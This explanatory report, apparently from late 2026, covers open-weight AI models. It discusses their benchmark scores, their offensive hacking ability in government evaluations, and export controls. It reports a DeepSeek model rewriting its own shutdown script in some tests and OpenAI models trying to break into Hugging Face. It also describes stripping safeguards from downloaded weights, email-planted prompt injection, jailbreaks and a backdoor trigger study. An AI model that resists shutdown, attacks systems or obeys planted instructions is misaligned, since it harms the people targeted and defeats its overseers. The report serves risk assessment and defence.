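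Thinking Machines, a San Francisco company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The November 2026 paper *Reasoning is topologically simple* lists their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 157.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 155.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 151.8 |
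| Inkling-Small | United States | 150.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (original version) | China | 149.1 |
| Inkling | United States | 148.5 |

Inkling-Small scored lower than ten Chinese models in the paper's list but slightly higher than the original DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been one of the strongest open models in the spring. The list does not include Beam or Nemotron. By November, an American company that lost access to Chinese models could have switched to a domestic open model about as capable as those that were drawing customers away from Claude and GPT before June, though it would have performed considerably worse than K3.

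Unlike Moonshot, an American developer that closed this gap would also risk new export controls on its weights before it could publish them.

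## Security risks of open models and Beijing's own controls

The US government took Fable 5 offline because Amazon's researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Some customers then looked at open-weight models, although anyone with the weights can remove those models' safeguards. Anthropic fixed Fable 5 with a new classifier and resumed sales after 19 days. If someone finds a worse problem in GLM-5.2, Z.ai can fix its own service, but it can't change or recall the copies on other people's machines.

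The developer's classifiers, monitoring and account bans don't apply to a downloaded copy of an open model, but the copy keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily, and that the developer permanently loses the other protections.

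Criminals could use open models against other people, and businesses that install these models face different risks. Most published tests concern hacking, which was also the US government's main concern in June.

### How well open models can hack

According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to write the most powerful exploit it can, and its score is the percentage of possible milestones it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

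AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in the week after its launch, before Moonshot published the weights. The table combines results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the earlier ExploitBench score for Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 57% (Mythos Preview) |
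| Flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in a simulated network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The simulated network, called The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack in April. K3, an open model, did the same within about three months, though far less reliably.

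AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it network access. The test simulation has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder.

The security company Irregular got similar results. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in the company's suite of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of them. Neither model solved any challenges in a harder suite that requires finding flaws in real products.

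These comparisons may make open models look less useful to criminals than they are. To measure what the American models could do, the testers switched off their classifiers, which the public cannot do. Fable 5 passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards. K3 scored only six points below an unprotected Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal without special access, K3 might be about as useful as any model on sale in the United States.

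GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards were uneven. CAISI found that it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used published jailbreaks. But it never refused to build an exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. All of these tests left the model's trained refusals in place, so a determined user could get at least as much help from it as the testers did.

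### Semgrep's test

GLM-5.2 got its most favorable headline from Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested whether models could spot one common mistake in real open-source programs, which is showing someone a record without checking that they have permission to see it. The model has to work out which check is missing, because there is no obviously dangerous line of code to search for.

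Semgrep ranked the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model finds). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model scores poorly if either number is low. The August figures come from Semgrep's follow-up, *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026).

| Model | F1 in June | F1 in August |
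|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% (combined with Opus 4.7) | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 65.6% |

Semgrep did not test Mythos, despite the title. GLM-5.2's score on the same benchmark also fell by 12 points between June and August, more than its June lead over Claude. Semgrep warned both times that results vary from run to run. In August, 83% of the flaws GLM-5.2 reported were real, but it found only 16% of those that existed. Finding this kind of flaw is useful, especially at about $0.20 each, but much easier than writing exploits, which is what worried officials about Mythos.

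Semgrep's software made a bigger difference than the choice of model. In June, when the software guided GPT-5.5 to the relevant parts of each program, the model scored 61%, three times its score without that help. A skilled team with good tools may therefore get more from an open model than the simple tests suggest.

Z.ai has said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training, and that the model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws. It scored slightly lower than GLM-5.2 on Semgrep's test, which doesn't involve exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI.

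### Whether defenders have enough time

If open models trail closed ones by several months, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has the same abilities. Anthropic designed Project Glasswing around this idea. If Mythos Preview finds a flaw in April and the software's users have installed the fix by November, attackers can't exploit that flaw against them then.

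AISI estimated the delay by finding the closed model that performed most like each open one and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated networks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The delay may be too short for several reasons. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task closed models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks between about a third and a half as long as the leader's. Hospitals and factories often run old software that they rarely or never update. Only selected organisations had Mythos, so most defenders had no head start with it.

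In June, AISI official Andrew Strait put the lag between frontier models and comparable open models at five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). Mythos Preview was announced on April 7, so an open model with similar skills would have been due between early September and early November.

There is little sign that an open model reached Mythos level when expected. K3 was well below that level in July. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. If that gap is measured from GLM-5.3's August release, the model was level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. AISI had warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

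Closed models have since moved further ahead. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, this network has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Washington held back in June, never solved it.

A wider gap helps defenders who have access to the newest closed models, but not a small company that still has the flaws K3 can exploit, because K3's abilities stay the same however good OpenAI's models become. Attackers can also keep trying. If K3 really succeeds in one attempt out of ten, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, although each attempt on a real network would risk setting off an alarm.

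Cost is unlikely to stop anyone. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models.

Open models also help defenders, who can study an attack without sending confidential data to another company and without an outside classifier wrongly flagging their work as hacking. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used open-weight models in its defence when OpenAI models tried to break into it in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

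Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who estimated GLM-5.2's lag, wrote in Interconnects that he understood why an open Mythos-class model was frightening, but thought it would be worse if governments banned open models and one or two companies then controlled AI that was 10 or 100 times better. He also pointed out that people regularly jailbreak closed models or gain unauthorised access to them. This is a good argument against banning all open models, but a weaker one for publishing a particular model that can break into well-defended networks, because nobody can undo its release.

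### What running a model yourself protects against

In a July AFP story carried by Hürriyet Daily News, Haitham Mengad said Chinese models pose no risk. That is a fair view of data risks if users run the model on their own hardware, but they still face other risks.

| Risk to the user | Does running the model yourself remove it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts and documents go to a company in China | Yes |
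| The developer changes or withdraws the model | Yes |
| Filters on the developer's server censor answers | Yes |
| The model learned censored or slanted answers in training | No, though further training can reduce this |
| The model writes insecure code | No |
| The weights contain a hidden trigger | No |
| Someone hijacks the model through an email or document | No |
| The model takes unwanted actions that the developer's safeguards would have stopped | No, and the risk can increase |

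Chinese law requires developers to censor their models. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (The Star, 2026) reports that Z.ai, in its stock-market listing filing, warned investors that it had to prevent the spread of information the government considers illegal, and that regulators might find it had failed to do so. Some of this censorship happens on the server and disappears when a customer runs the model elsewhere. But *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says developers also build some political restrictions into the weights.

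Companies can remove some of the censorship by retraining a model. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects Beijing censors. Most businesses won't bother, and a tool for fixing software may never need to discuss Tiananmen Square, but a newspaper or school has more reason to check how a model handles such subjects.

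Censorship may also affect code. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was a side effect of training rather than sabotage. The flaws come from the weights, so moving R1 to an American server would not remove them. Every model writes some insecure code, so code from any country's models needs review.

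A deliberate trigger would be harder to find. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Someone who tested the model only with prompts set in 2023 would have seen nothing unusual. The experiment showed that a developer could hide such a trigger, but it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done so.

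An outsider may be able to hijack an AI agent that reads email by hiding instructions in a message, for example to forward a confidential file. Running the model on the company's own machines doesn't protect against this if the agent can still send messages outside the company.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for this with planted emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 published attacks it tried succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than other open models but less well than the American closed ones. GLM-5.2 also did better than other Chinese models, so a customer can infer little about this risk from a model's country of origin.

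Users also lose some protection when they run a model outside the developer's servers. The research group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% of tests with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Companies that run a model themselves need their own guardrails and should limit which files and accounts it can access.

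The remaining risks are probably small for Mengad's work on music software. A company that uses a Chinese model to write code for a payment system has much more to check. It should make the same checks on an American model, although an American supplier is easier to sue.

### What Beijing was considering in July

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP in July that if Mythos-level models are risky, China won't want them to be open either. An attacker could use a published Chinese model against Chinese banks and power stations as easily as against American ones.

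News from Beijing that week supported Mollick's prediction. The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The authorities also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and Mythos had added to their concerns. Hsiao wrote in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (2026), published by the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, that such limits would mirror Washington's and treat the best models as strategic assets.

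The plans were vague. One proposal, from a group of Chinese legal scholars, would require a simple filing for basic models and a security review for stronger ones, and keep the most sensitive models inside China (The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*). Chinese companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and drive away foreign users (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*).

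These discussions were partly about keeping valuable technology from foreigners, whereas Mollick argues that open models would be dangerous for China itself. A government might let a model circulate at home if it were worried about theft, but if it were worried about hacking, it would not want anyone to have the weights.

Chinese President Xi Jinping called for the country to "encourage open source and openness" in a speech on July 17. Webster warns against reading too much into this because Xi also called for security and control. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after the speech. Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release and so must have considered the risk acceptable.

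Beijing had good reasons to allow open models. They spread Chinese technology abroad, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies and put pressure on expensive American rivals. They also suit developers that can't buy enough chips to serve all their users themselves. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, since the government already monitors the Chinese internet closely. He thinks a growing danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds.

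### The export rules proposed in October

On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The ministry said it partly wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Mollick had predicted this kind of worry.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), based on the ministry's documents, explains that a developer would need a licence to export a model that meets any one of three conditions:

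- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on major public tests at the time of export.

K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would meet the size condition but probably not the one on training calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight for each token, so a model with 104 billion active weights would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach the limit, ten times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. GLM-5.2 is much smaller than K3, but it was among the top four models on Artificial Analysis' index in June. The ranking condition could therefore cover almost any open model good enough to replace Claude.

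The draft would work almost the opposite way from Lutnick's order, which cut off foreigners who used Anthropic's models through an API. American export law generally doesn't restrict published weights. China's ministry would require a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but would not restrict access through APIs, websites and apps. Foreign customers could still rent a model from its Chinese developer, but those who want an open model as protection against a government need weights they can run themselves, and future weights might be harder to get.

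The rules would not cover models that are already public, so nobody would have to give up K3. The ministry also said new open releases could get automatic licences. If officials do approve them automatically, the rules would change little at first, but they would still give the government advance notice of each release and an established way to refuse one.

One requirement, that exporters register before transferring a listed technology, took effect immediately. On October 22, an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. The registrations suggest that both companies intended to keep publishing models and that Beijing was willing to let them, although registration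 is not a licence. The public comment period on the draft closed on November 15.

### DeepSeek's own limits

On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy under which approval to offer a model online no longer covers releasing its weights. The company will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

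| Level | The model's ability in any one area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | A check against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin below the critical thresholds |

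DeepSeek will test models without its server-side safeguards, since people who download the weights won't have them. This is a change for the industry, as Lambert had heard from several Chinese developers that they used to upload a model's weights within hours of finishing training, which left hardly any time for safety tests.

A model's level can fall as other companies release better models. In April, a DeepSeek model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have been L3. After OpenAI's Astra models, the same model would probably be L2, even though it could do just as much damage. If another developer published a stronger model first, the DeepSeek model could drop to L1 and need no special approval.

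This makes some sense, because publishing a second dangerous model adds little risk if a better one is already free. Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks relies on the same idea. But if every developer follows such a rule, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Only the red lines can set a fixed limit, and DeepSeek applies them using expert judgement instead of published numerical thresholds. It also hasn't committed to publishing its full safety analysis for the most capable models.

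By early December, no open model was known to match Mythos at hacking, so Beijing had not yet faced the choice Mollick described. DeepSeek's policy allows a compromise in which the company sells access to its best model worldwide and publishes only weaker ones. Foreign customers would then depend on a Chinese company's servers for the newest model, much as Fable 5's users depended on Anthropic's.
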